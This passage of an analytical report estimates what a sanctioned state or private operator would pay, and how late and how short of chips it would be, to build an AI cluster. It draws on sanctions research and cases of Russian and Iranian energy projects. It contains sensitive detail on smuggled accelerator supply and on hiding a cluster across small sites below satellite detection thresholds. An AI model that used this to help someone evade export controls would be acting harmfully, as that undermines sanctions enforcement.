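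The Moscow Times is probably right. Korhonen and Simola describe their method as comparing the prices of China's exports to Russia with those of its exports to other destinations. Ma's version is also hard to reconcile with another of their results. Across 14 exporting countries, the price of controlled goods sold to Russia rose by an average of 75%, according to Ukrinform's *China raises prices on military-related exports to Russia due to sanctions*.

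On that reading, the price Russia paid China rose about 72% relative to what other buyers paid (1.87 ÷ 1.09 = 1.72). Russia also often got less for its money. For example, the value of China's ball bearing exports to Russia rose 76% while the quantity fell 13%, so the average price doubled.

The KSE Institute, a Ukrainian research group, reported a much larger figure in July 2026. In *Russian CHP Imports Tracker*, Risinger and Hilgenstock (2026) studied 50 types of war-critical goods, such as microchips, bearings and machine tools. They found that Russia paid China about four times the normal price in 2025, a premium of about 300%. Across all suppliers, however, the premium was below 50% for most of the war.

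Both figures can be right because they compare the price Russia pays with different baselines. The 300% figure uses the price China's other customers pay, while the figure below 50% uses the average price that all importers pay all exporters. For example, China might sell a part to most customers for $10 and to Russia for $40, while the world average, which includes expensive German and Japanese versions, is $35. Russia would then pay 300% more than China's other customers but only 14% more than the world average. Russia's overall premium is also lower because its other suppliers charge it little extra for many electronic components and less than the world price for wireless and navigation equipment.

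Sanctions did not cause all of the 300%. Risinger and Hilgenstock make no causal claim, and they note that Russia already paid China a premium in 2021, perhaps because it bought better products or placed smaller orders.

*Working Around Sanctions* (Emlinger and Lefebvre, 2025), from the French research institute CEPII, separates the change in Russia's import prices from their starting level. It compares what each country charged Russia with what it charged other buyers for the same product, before and after February 2022. By this measure, Russia's import prices rose by 13% on average, and by 122% for war-critical goods from countries that had not sanctioned Russia. If Russia had already paid a premium of about 80% on such goods in 2021, a 122% price rise would bring the premium to about 300%.

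The 122% increase has two parts. Sellers raised their prices by about 45%, and the ratio of the price at the Russian border to the price at export rose by 53% (1.45 × 1.53 = 2.22). The difference between those two prices covers freight and insurance, and may also include intermediaries' markups. Freight should matter much less for accelerators, because a $7.5 million rack weighs only about 1.5 tonnes.

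The change since 2021 is the best guide to how much sanctions add to costs. By these estimates, it is roughly 70–120% for restricted goods from countries that still sell to Russia. The mid-2026 premium on smuggled Nvidia servers is within that range, although the premium on the same servers was only 14% in late 2025.

### How much of the lost trade Russia replaced

If some goods never arrive, the loss is greater than the higher prices alone. *Trade sanctions*, a Bank of Finland paper by Egorov, Korovkin and colleagues (2025), measures the missing imports using difference-in-differences. It compares how imports of sanctioned and unsanctioned goods changed after the invasion. The difference between the two changes estimates the effect of sanctions, provided that both groups would otherwise have followed the same path. The two groups moved together before the war, which supports that assumption.

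Russia's imports of goods from countries that had banned their export fell 55% relative to unsanctioned trade. Its imports of the same products from friendlier countries, such as China and Turkey, rose nearly 150%, but from a smaller base. Total imports of sanctioned products were down 27% through 2023, so Russia had replaced about half of what it lost.

Emlinger and Lefebvre seem more optimistic about Russia's ability to adapt. They found that by 2023, countries that had not sanctioned Russia had fully replaced the lost import volume for 37% of sanctioned products and 73% of war-critical ones. But Risinger and Hilgenstock found that the total value of Russia's war-critical imports fell by more than half for an extended period.

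The studies use different customs records and count different things. The 73% figure gives every product the same weight, so it can reflect recovery in many small products even if a few large ones have not recovered. Parts for radar, transmission and display equipment are one of the most valuable categories on the KSE list. China's share of Russia's imports of these parts rose from 39% to 81%, but the value of China's sales fell by more than half.

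Ito (2026), in *EU's Export Embargoes on Russia*, found that extra sales by friendlier countries made up for about half of the $20 billion fall in EU exports of sanctioned goods in 2022, and nearly all of the further fall in 2023. Ito compared each year with the one before, so the half that wasn't replaced in 2022 may still have been missing in 2023. The figures are also in dollars, and the same money buys fewer goods after a large price rise.

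The studies disagree about where the replacement goods came from. Egorov and colleagues attribute almost all of the increase in Russia's imports from friendlier countries to goods made elsewhere and shipped through them. Two-thirds of it came from countries that had imposed sanctions. Ito found only limited evidence of such rerouting from the EU. Chupilkin, Javorcik and Plekhanov found that extra EU exports to three countries in the Caucasus and Central Asia matched only a small fraction of the EU's lost sales to Russia.

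Egorov and colleagues have the most direct evidence because they used Russian customs records, which list both the country that made the goods and the country that shipped them. Ito had to infer rerouting from national totals, and Chupilkin's team looked at only a few routes. On this evidence, Russian companies seem to have mostly kept buying the original products rather than equivalents from other countries, much as Chinese AI developers still choose Nvidia when they can get it.

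### Why some projects worked and others did not

Five factors might explain the differences between the projects: the number of companies that could supply the missing part, help from a large foreign state, political priority, whether equipment arrived before sanctions began, and whether part of the project was useful on its own. Ten projects are too few to separate these factors statistically, but comparing similar projects helps.

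The same government backed Iran LNG and the later South Pars phases, which faced similar sanctions and used gas from the same field. The main difference seems to be the number of suppliers. Many companies sell parts for the South Pars phases, and Iranian contractors eventually finished most of them. The LNG plant stopped halfway because only a few companies make liquefaction units and none delivered one.

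Prices also rise when there are few suppliers. Russia can buy computer-controlled machine tools from almost no country but China, and Risinger and Hilgenstock found that it paid a premium of nearly 300% on them in 2025. Integrated circuits had some of the smallest premiums, but these are mostly common chips, and far fewer companies make leading accelerators.

A product's complexity may matter less than expected to whether Russia can make its own substitute. IntelliNews reports that Simola, one of the BOFIT economists, found no direct link between the two. Russian factories failed to replace simple cables but replaced fairly complex radio equipment.

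Early delivery of equipment can make up for a shortage of suppliers, as it did for the first train of Arctic LNG 2 and the Crimean power stations.

Help from a large foreign state is useful but neither necessary nor sufficient. Iran built centrifuges, most of its gas phases and a refinery largely without it. CNPC left Phase 11 twice, and Chinese modules have not restarted work on Train 3. Foreign help was most valuable where few others were willing to provide it, as when Russia completed Bushehr and China bought gas from Arctic LNG 2.

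Political priority better explains why projects continued than whether they succeeded. Nearly all ten had strong government support, including the three that produced nothing, so it can't explain why those three failed. It does explain why Iran was still paying for Bushehr after more than thirty years, when most commercial owners would have given up.

If supplies stop partway through a project, the operator has something useful only if the finished parts work on their own. Nord Stream 2 could not carry gas with 94% of its pipe laid, while each South Pars phase and each Arctic LNG 2 train can operate without the others. A partly filled AI cluster is more like South Pars, because the chips already installed can run without the rest.

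A permit is like a part with a single supplier, as Gazprom found when Germany refused to let the finished pipeline open.

### Ordinary overruns, war and mismanagement

Sanctions are only one possible cause of these delays and costs. *The Effects of Economic Sanctions on Russia* (Simola, 2026) warns that the war and commodity prices affect the Russian economy at the same time as sanctions, so it is very difficult to isolate the effect of sanctions on GDP.

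The price studies have a similar problem. Emlinger and Lefebvre measured how prices changed for Russia after February 2022, so their results include war risk and companies' reluctance to deal with Russia. For suppliers in countries that had not sanctioned Russia, their estimates imply increases of about 23% for sanctioned goods and 21% for unsanctioned ones, so being on a sanctions list made little difference to the average product's price. Korhonen and Simola, in contrast, found no average price change for uncontrolled goods across 14 countries. They studied a different group of exporters, which may explain part of the disagreement.

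The estimate of lost imports is stronger evidence of cause and effect because Egorov and colleagues compared sanctioned products with unsanctioned ones in the same broad category at the same time. If the war raised demand for all electronics, for example, the increase would affect both groups and largely cancel out.

The simplest way to check how much sanctions delayed the projects is to subtract an ordinary overrun. The average overruns Flyvbjerg reports could account for nearly all of the delay in Crimea and, if Akkuyu was a typical reactor project, all of the delay there. At Bushehr, pressure on suppliers probably caused less than three of the Russian phase's ten years of delay. Sanctions added about 11 months to the domestic South Pars phases, or 41 if the contractors' inexperience counts as an effect of sanctions.

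In the cases where the evidence allows the effect of sanctions to be separated from other causes, sanctions account for between zero and about three and a half years of delay. The refinery was delayed by seven years, but the effects of sanctions, funding problems and contractors are too hard to separate.

Subtracting an average can also hide the effect of sanctions on a builder that would otherwise have done better than average. Novatek, for example, had finished Yamal LNG's third train a year early. The averages also include badly managed projects, and sanctions can worsen management by driving away experienced contractors.

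### Projects that never began

The table leaves out every project that sanctions stopped at the planning stage. A few of these are public, such as the ten supercomputers a Russian team proposed in 2023. Most of them probably leave no record, because a company that can't get a loan has little reason to announce the plant it would have built.

The missing group could be large. Simola reports that foreign lending and investment in Russia collapsed after 2022 and that countries that had not imposed sanctions did not make up the loss. Some of the lost loans would have paid for new factories and power stations.

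Seven of the ten projects have produced some output, but this is not a 70% success rate for projects proposed under sanctions, because the sample excludes any that sanctions stopped before construction. If there were ten similar projects of that kind, the rate would be seven in twenty, or 35%. Average delays are also too low if they cover only finished projects, because the delays at Iran LNG and Train 3 are still growing.

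The cases may also leave out smaller projects that went smoothly under sanctions, because journalists and researchers pay more attention to projects in trouble. The missing cancellations bias the sample in the other direction and probably matter more, since governments tend to rescue the large, prestigious projects that attract attention.

### How far the record applies to a private operator

Most of these projects had a state to absorb their losses. Simola cites finance ministry figures that put Russia's support for its economy at 12–13% of GDP over 2022–2025, and key sectors also received subsidised loans. A private operator would get neither the support nor the loans unless a government adopted its project.

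Ordinary Russian companies are a closer comparison. Egorov and colleagues studied the accounts of more than two million of them and found that companies that had imported goods that later came under sanctions lost 14% of their revenue relative to others, and those in science and technology lost about 20%. The government did not make up for the lost revenue, and the value of the public contracts these companies won fell by 31%. State support seems to have gone to favoured sectors and projects rather than to every company that lost a supplier. But these companies were already operating when the sanctions arrived, while a new cluster without accelerators would have no revenue.

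A private buyer would also face harder payment terms. *Trading around Geopolitics* (Corsetti, Demir and Javorcik, 2026) found that Turkish exporters charged Russian customers more after the invasion and shifted towards payment in advance. At 20% interest, paying six months before delivery adds 10% to the cost of the goods. The buyer also loses the money if the goods never arrive, and a private body has less power than a state to make an intermediary return it.

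The lessons about suppliers, early delivery and partial use apply to every operator, because they depend on the equipment rather than its owner. The examples of persistence don't apply to every operator, since Iran could wait 16 years for Russia to finish Bushehr, while a private operator's accelerators would lose most of their value in about five years.

A private operator might avoid part of the price increase that Russia faced. Emlinger and Lefebvre's results suggest that some of the increase was a premium for selling to Russia at all, since prices rose for unsanctioned goods too. An unsanctioned company in a neutral country would not pay that premium unless its suppliers came to see it as a similar risk.

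## A worked estimate for a sanctioned AI cluster

No operator under heavy sanctions has published the accounts of a large AI cluster, so the only way to estimate the cost is to add up the parts. The estimate below covers two cluster sizes. The small cluster has the computing power of 100,000 H100s, which would have made it the largest in the world in September 2024. The large one draws a gigawatt and has the computing power of about a million H100s. Most of the inputs come from the cases in earlier sections, but a few are guesses.

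### What an ordinary buyer would pay

ChinaTalk estimates that Nvidia's eight-accelerator H200 server, which uses as much power as the H100 version, draws 10.2 kilowatts, plus about 0.4 kilowatts for networking. The small cluster would need 12,500 of these servers, which would draw about 132 megawatts with networking but before cooling.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* puts the cost of a data centre at $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, which is the electricity for servers and networking alone. Computing hardware accounts for $26 billion of that and construction for $12 billion. Epoch AI uses the same figures for every site because the cost of AI chips per watt has hardly changed. At that rate, the small cluster would cost $5.0 billion. Adding up 100,000 H100s at $25,000 each, a fifth more for networking, and construction at the same $12 billion per gigawatt gives a similar total of $4.6 billion.

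At Bernstein's estimate of $39.5 billion, the gigawatt site would have about 256,000 current accelerators, with the combined computing power of roughly a million H100s. This size is realistic, since Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, a profile of the SpaceXAI site in Memphis, estimates that the Memphis site had 1.11 million H100-equivalents on 946 megawatts of IT power in June 2026.

In Bernstein's breakdown, computing hardware accounts for 68% of the budget, mechanical and electrical work, including power and cooling, accounts for 21%, and land and buildings account for 11%. Epoch AI's figures also put computing hardware at 68%.

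### How much more a sanctioned operator would pay

The cost multiple is how much a sanctioned operator pays for each unit of useful computing, compared with an ordinary one:

cost multiple = sum of (cost share × (1 + price premium)) ÷ relative utilisation

Relative utilisation is the useful work the operator gets from its hardware, as a percentage of what an ordinary operator would get from the same hardware. An operator that pays 50% more and gets 75% as much work has a multiple of 1.5 ÷ 0.75, or 2.

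| Input | Cost share | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Premium on computing hardware | 68% | 30% | 95% | 190% |
| Premium on power, cooling and electrical work | 21% | 5% | 23% | 72% |
| Premium on land and buildings | 11% | 0% | 10% | 23% |
| Relative utilisation | | 95% | 80% | 60% |

The low hardware premium is about what Russian buyers seem to have paid for Dell servers in 2024. The middle premium is the midpoint of the 80–110% range for smuggled Nvidia servers in mid-2026, and is near the top of Epoch AI's range for resold chips, 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. The high premium is based on the mid-2026 price relative to the lowest American price in press reports, and also allows for the effect of a very large order on a small market.

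There is no good evidence on what a sanctioned data centre would pay for transformers or cooling plant. The low and middle premiums come from the study of South Pars, which put the extra cost of money transfers at 5%, and of transfers and intermediaries together at about 23%. The high premium is the relative rise in the prices China charged Russia for sanctioned goods. The premiums on land and buildings are guesses, since most of that money goes to local builders.

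The middle figure for relative utilisation starts from the faults in Meta's training of Llama 3, which imply that about 9% of accelerators develop a fault each year. An operator that could neither repair nor replace them would lose more than a third of its chips over five years and have an average of about 80% working during that time. This estimate is pessimistic about repairs, since technicians can fix many faults, but it leaves out the time lost to mismatched chips and missing support.

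The high-cost case is based on the training performance of Huawei's Ascend chips. *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Cunningham 2026) estimates that Nvidia's GB300 is about five times as fast as an Ascend on paper but eight to ten times as fast in actual training. By that estimate, the share of its rated speed that an Ascend reaches in training is 50–63% of the share a GB300 reaches. Smuggled Nvidia chips should do better unless the operator has to combine many different chip models.

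In the middle case, the premiums raise the bill to 0.68 × 1.95 + 0.21 × 1.23 + 0.11 × 1.10 = 1.71 times the ordinary bill. Dividing by 0.8 gives a cost multiple of 2.1.

| Result | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bill, compared with an ordinary buyer's | 1.2 times | 1.7 times | 2.5 times |
| Cost multiple for useful computing | 1.3 | 2.1 | 4.1 |
| Bill for the small cluster | $6.1bn | $8.5bn | $12.3bn |
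| Bill for the gigawatt site | $48bn | $67bn | $98bn |

The small cluster probably belongs between the low and middle cases, because its operator could wait for good offers and buy in many separate lots. The gigawatt site belongs between the middle and high cases, because its orders would push up the price for everyone.

Buying Ascends openly would not save much. ChinaTalk prices Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, which has the computing power of about 300 H100s, at $8 million. The small cluster would need about 330 of these, for $2.6 billion. It would also need far more electricity. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, a profile of Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia, estimates that the centre uses 170 megawatts of IT power for 81,000 H100-equivalents. At that rate, 100,000 H100-equivalents would need 210 megawatts, which would add $2.5 billion in construction costs.

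The total is $5.2 billion, but Ascends do much less useful work in training, so matching 100,000 H100s would cost about $9 billion. Smuggled H100s would cost $10.7 billion for the same useful work in the middle case. If CloudMatrix prices have risen by 50%, as Chinese makers' prices for some AI chips did in 2026, the Ascends would cost more than $11 billion.

### How late the cluster would open

Sanctions added between zero and about three and a half years to the earlier projects for which the causes of delay can be separated. The estimate uses delays of six months, fifteen months and three years. Six months is the midpoint of the range for the Crimean power stations. Fifteen months is the least time Rosatom took to replace the German switchgear at Akkuyu. Three years is probably too long for a data centre, since even a very large one is much simpler to build than a reactor or a refinery.

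If the largest clusters grow g-fold each year, opening a cluster d years late multiplies its size relative to them by g^(−d). With 2.5-fold growth, a one-year delay reduces that relative size to 1 ÷ 2.5, or 40%, of what was intended.

Estimates of the growth rate differ. Epoch AI found in June 2026 that the record for computing power at a single site was doubling every seven months, or growing 3.3-fold a year. The pace has held since then. Epoch AI's latest figure for Colossus 2 is 1.475 million H100-equivalents, slightly above the 1.4 million that the trend implies for late November.

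Plans for the next year suggest slower growth. Epoch AI projects that Meta's Hyperion site will reach a record 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028. That implies growth of about 2.3-fold a year, the same rate Epoch AI finds for the record for power at a single site, which doubles every ten months. Some plans will slip, and others may not be public yet.

Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found almost the same rate for the leading machines over a longer period, with performance doubling every nine months. The middle estimate uses 2.5-fold annual growth.

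| Yearly growth | Six months late | Fifteen months late | Three years late |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3-fold | 55% | 23% | 3% |
| 2.5-fold | 63% | 32% | 6% |
| 2.3-fold | 66% | 35% | 8% |

At a discount rate of 10% a year, opening a train at a gas plant fifteen months late lowers the value of its income by about 11%, while the same delay lowers an AI cluster's relative size by 68%.

The comparison is fair only for an operator that wants to compete with the leaders. The accelerators are as fast in 2028 as they would have been in 2026, so a government that wants a capable model for its own ministries might lose little more than the fifteen months.

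### How many chips it could get

A gigawatt site needs about 4% of Nvidia's yearly output, and a sanctioned buyer has to find those chips in a much smaller market than an ordinary buyer does.

| Supply | H100-equivalents | Needed for 100,000 | Needed for 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's output, 2026 | 23 million | 0.4% | 4% |
| Huawei's output, 2026 | 880,000 | 11% | 1.1 times |
| Huawei's chips better suited to training, 2026 | 500,000 | 20% | 2 times |
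| Smuggled into China, 2025 | 480,000 | 21% | 2.1 times |
| Largest alleged smuggling scheme | 141,000 | 71% | 7 times |
| Dell servers shipped to Russia, 2024 | 8,000 | 12.5 times | 125 times |

Neither size would be easy to fill. CNAS (2025), a study from the Center for a New American Security, searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. The server listings that gave a quantity offered about 1,200 accelerators on average, so a buyer of 100,000 H100s would have to buy the full stock of more than 80 such sellers. The sellers' figures, which CNAS considers unreliable, imply a total stock of about 100,000 H100s in December 2024, enough for one small cluster.

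Large orders also attract attention. Epoch AI's study of smuggling describes a $120 million order for 2,400 chips, placed for a Chinese electrical appliance maker. The order was big enough to trigger an inspection by Nvidia. The hardware for the small cluster would cost as much as 55 of those orders.

Huawei has little to spare either. According to Cunningham, the founder of DeepSeek, one of China's best-known AI developers, reportedly told investors in July 2026 that his company had been allocated roughly 16,000 Huawei accelerators. The small cluster would take 200,000 of Huawei's 950DT training chips, which is more than twelve times DeepSeek's allocation and over 60% of the 320,000 that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026.

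The estimate assumes that smuggling stays at its 2025 volume and that one operator gets 25%, 10% or 5% of it. The 25% figure is a little more than the Supermicro scheme's alleged share of all chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025. The 5% figure is about the size of the Dell shipments to Russia relative to the chip-smuggling trade into China in 2024. The 10% figure is a guess. The estimate also assumes that the operator starts buying chips when construction begins and that an ordinary site takes 18 months to build.

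| | Low-cost case | Middle case | High-cost case |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100-equivalents bought each year | 120,000 | 48,000 | 24,000 |
| Time to collect 100,000 | 10 months | 25 months | 50 months |
| Time to collect 1 million | 8 years | 21 years | 42 years |
| Site opens, after the start of construction | 24 months | 33 months | 54 months |
| Chips collected by then | 240,000 | 132,000 | 108,000 |

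In all three cases the operator has enough chips for the small cluster before the site is ready, so price and construction are the main limits. The gigawatt site would open only 11% to 24% full, and most of its first chips would be obsolete or broken before the last ones arrived. An operator that expected this would build a site for perhaps 100,000 to 250,000 H100-equivalents and save the rest of the construction budget.

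A higher offer would bring in some more chips, mostly by outbidding Chinese buyers. Even all the smuggled supply would take two years to fill a gigawatt site. The price of a B300 server in China doubled between late 2025 and the summer of 2026, after the crackdown, and there was no sign that the higher price had restored the lost supply.

The trade could still grow. The computing power traded tripled between 2024 and 2025, and each new generation of chips fits more computing power into a suitcase or a shipping container. The trade may also have a larger pool of chips to draw on. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites figures in which 3.36 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips belong to smaller companies or unknown owners outside China. Most of these chips are probably in lawful use, but they are harder to track than those at Microsoft or Meta.

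Delay and scarcity together would leave the two sites with similar amounts of compute. If both were due to open in late November 2026 but opened fifteen months late, the record would by then be about 4.6 million H100-equivalents, assuming 2.5-fold growth. The small cluster would have 2.2% of that and the partly filled gigawatt site 2.8%, before any loss from poor utilisation.

A cluster of that size could still train a strong model. Cunningham estimates that 50,000 of Nvidia's GB300s could in theory complete the main training run for a model like Kimi K3 in about five days. The small cluster, at 80% relative utilisation, would need about eight days. That run may account for only a fifth or less of the computing needed to develop a model, so the whole programme would take at least 40 days of the cluster's time.

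That estimate depends on a guess about how much text Moonshot used to train Kimi K3, and Moonshot also had experienced engineers. But it suggests that a sanctioned operator with 100,000 H100-equivalents would have enough compute to build a model close to the mid-2026 frontier. The operator would have far less compute than its rivals for running many copies of the model or testing new ideas.

### Paying for it

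The small cluster would need $8.5 billion in the middle case, most of it in cash. An intermediary would probably want payment before delivery, and a bank has little reason to accept chips as collateral when the borrower may be unable to prove it bought them legally.

Russia could afford that. The bill is about 16% of the $53 billion left in the liquid part of its National Wealth Fund in July 2025. The gigawatt site would cost $67 billion, more than all of it. The government could raise more by borrowing or printing roubles, but intermediaries in Hong Kong or Dubai would want dollars or yuan.

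A private operator would struggle to pay for even the small cluster. Moonshot, which has one of the best records of any Chinese developer and faces no sanctions like those on Russia, raised $3.5 billion in its latest funding round, Cunningham's article reports. That would pay for about 40% of the small cluster. An unlisted private operator might borrow for the building and power equipment, which it can lawfully buy in its own name, and use its owners' money for the chips.

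Borrowing widens the cost gap between sanctioned and ordinary operators. Epoch AI assumes an American technology company pays about 24 cents a year for each dollar it spends on servers, including the cost of capital. A five-year loan at Russia's 20% rate costs 33 cents a year per dollar. The small cluster's computing hardware would then cost $2.2 billion a year in the middle case, compared with $0.8 billion for an ordinary buyer. Inflation of about 10% would reduce the real cost to around $1.7 billion, still twice what an ordinary buyer pays.

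How long the hardware lasts matters as much as the interest rate. In Epoch AI's model of an ordinary gigawatt site, the total yearly cost is $8.5 billion, but rises to $13 billion if the servers last three years and falls to $7 billion if they last seven. ChinaTalk uses three years, though it notes that owners may replace working chips because new ones are cheaper to run. A sanctioned operator would keep its chips longer, since replacing them means paying the premium and searching for sellers again.

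Spending the same amount again on new hardware after five years would bring the small cluster's ten-year cost to $15 billion, compared with $8.4 billion for an ordinary operator. The second purchase would buy more computing power, since newer chips do more work for the money. Iran's Bushehr reactor, by contrast, needs fuel and maintenance but can run for decades on the same main equipment.

Electricity is a small part of the total cost. *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* estimates it at about $1.3 billion a year for a gigawatt at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, or roughly $170 million for the small cluster. Russian or Iranian gas could therefore save an operator money without changing the total much.

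A cluster that serves only its owner earns nothing to repay these costs. Arctic LNG 2, by contrast, brings in more than a billion dollars a year even when selling at a 30–40% discount. American developers can borrow against expected income from customers, and Epoch AI concluded from a study of Anthropic that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to their growth. A sanctioned state would have to treat its cluster as a budget expense, more like a weapons programme, and a private operator would need owners willing to fund it without a return.

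### Where a cluster differs from a gas plant or a reactor

The record of energy projects is in some ways too pessimistic a guide to clusters, because a cluster can open one hall at a time. Horinger had 19,000 H100-equivalents running in June 2025, 41,000 in May 2026 and 81,000 that August. The operator can start with only part of the money, learn from the first hall, and stop after any hall. A fifth of the small cluster would cost $1.7 billion in the middle case.

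Horinger is also the closest real example of the small cluster. It took 34 months from the start of land clearing to reach its present size, about as long as in the middle case. However, Huawei makes its own chips and may have chosen to build slowly. Huawei reportedly hasn't filled all its space, and Epoch AI assumes that only about 76% of the racks are in use, based on a figure for the surrounding district.

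The owner of a cluster also avoids the trouble Novatek had with tankers and buyers, because it can use the computing power on the day the cluster opens.

Unlike a gas plant or a reactor, an AI cluster may not need one large site. Scher and Thiergart expect advances in distributed training, which splits a training run between sites, to let many data centres act as one. They suggest that groups of about 5,000 chips could take part. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites reliably detect data centres above about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100-equivalents, and may miss smaller ones. A private body that wanted to hide the small cluster could in principle divide it between a dozen sites. The slower links between sites would reduce its speed somewhat, and each site would need its own staff, permits and power connection.

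In other respects, the energy projects understate how hard a cluster would be to build. Novatek replaced American turbines with Chinese ones, and Rosatom replaced German switchgear, but the leading accelerators have no equal substitute. Their supply chain also depends on only a few makers of processors, memory and lithography machines. Koopmanschap and Barten also point to the packaging that joins processors to their memory, which TSMC dominates too. A government that wants to prevent a new supplier from emerging therefore has very few companies to watch.

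Iran's contractors could spend more than a decade on some phases of South Pars and still produce useful gas, but an AI cluster that took ten years to assemble would be obsolete by the time it was finished.

A large AI cluster is also harder to maintain than the turbines in Crimea. The turbines could run for about three years between major repairs, but a cluster needs spare accelerators every week and software updates whenever developers adopt new methods. If a network of 100,000 smuggled Nvidia chips keeps crashing, its owner can't get help from the manufacturer, whereas Ascend owners can ask Huawei, provided it has engineers available.

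There is now some evidence that determined engineers can train a large model on Chinese chips. The Chinese delivery company Meituan says it trained LongCat 2.0, a 1.6-trillion-parameter model, on more than 50,000 domestic accelerators without having to repeat any of the run. Cunningham finds the claim technically plausible and thinks the chips were probably Ascend 910Bs. However, Meituan was working inside China, with the chipmakers nearby, and its model was competent but some way below the best.

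Akkuyu and Arctic LNG 2 are a reasonable guide to how late a data centre's transformers, turbines, cooling and payments would arrive, because theirs were much alike. The analogy works badly for the chips. Accelerators are more like the liquefaction unit that Iran LNG never received, except that an operator can buy them a few at a time.

### Which inputs matter most

Changing one input at a time from the middle case shows which ones drive the cost multiple of 2.1.

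| Input changed | Range | Cost multiple |
|---|---|---|
| Premium on computing hardware | 30% to 190% | 1.6 to 2.9 |
| Relative utilisation | 95% to 60% | 1.8 to 2.8 |
| Premium on power, cooling and electrical work | 5% to 72% | 2.1 to 2.3 |
| Premium on land and buildings | 0% to 23% | 2.1 throughout |

The price of the chips and the skill of the engineers therefore account for nearly all the uncertainty about cost. The evidence on price is decent, although it moved from 14% to over 100% in less than a year. The evidence on utilisation is much weaker, because no operator of a large cluster of smuggled chips has published how well it runs.

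For the gigawatt site, the number of chips the operator can find matters far more than their price. If the operator raises its share of the smuggled supply from 5% to 25%, its yearly purchases increase fivefold, while going from the highest to the lowest chip premium cuts the cost multiple by less than half. The total volume of smuggling is also uncertain. Epoch AI's range for 2025 is 189,000 to 1.3 million H100-equivalents, so a 10% share could be anywhere from 19,000 to 130,000 a year.

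For an operator that wants to compete, delay has the largest effect. Opening three years late instead of six months late reduces the cluster's relative size by a factor of ten. The choice of growth rate changes the result much less for any delay under two years.

Power equipment therefore matters out of proportion to its share of the budget. In the small cluster, raising the premium on power, cooling and electrical work from 23% to 72% would add about $0.5 billion to the $8.5 billion bill. If the extra money sped up delivery enough to cut the delay from fifteen months to six, the cluster would open at twice the relative size.
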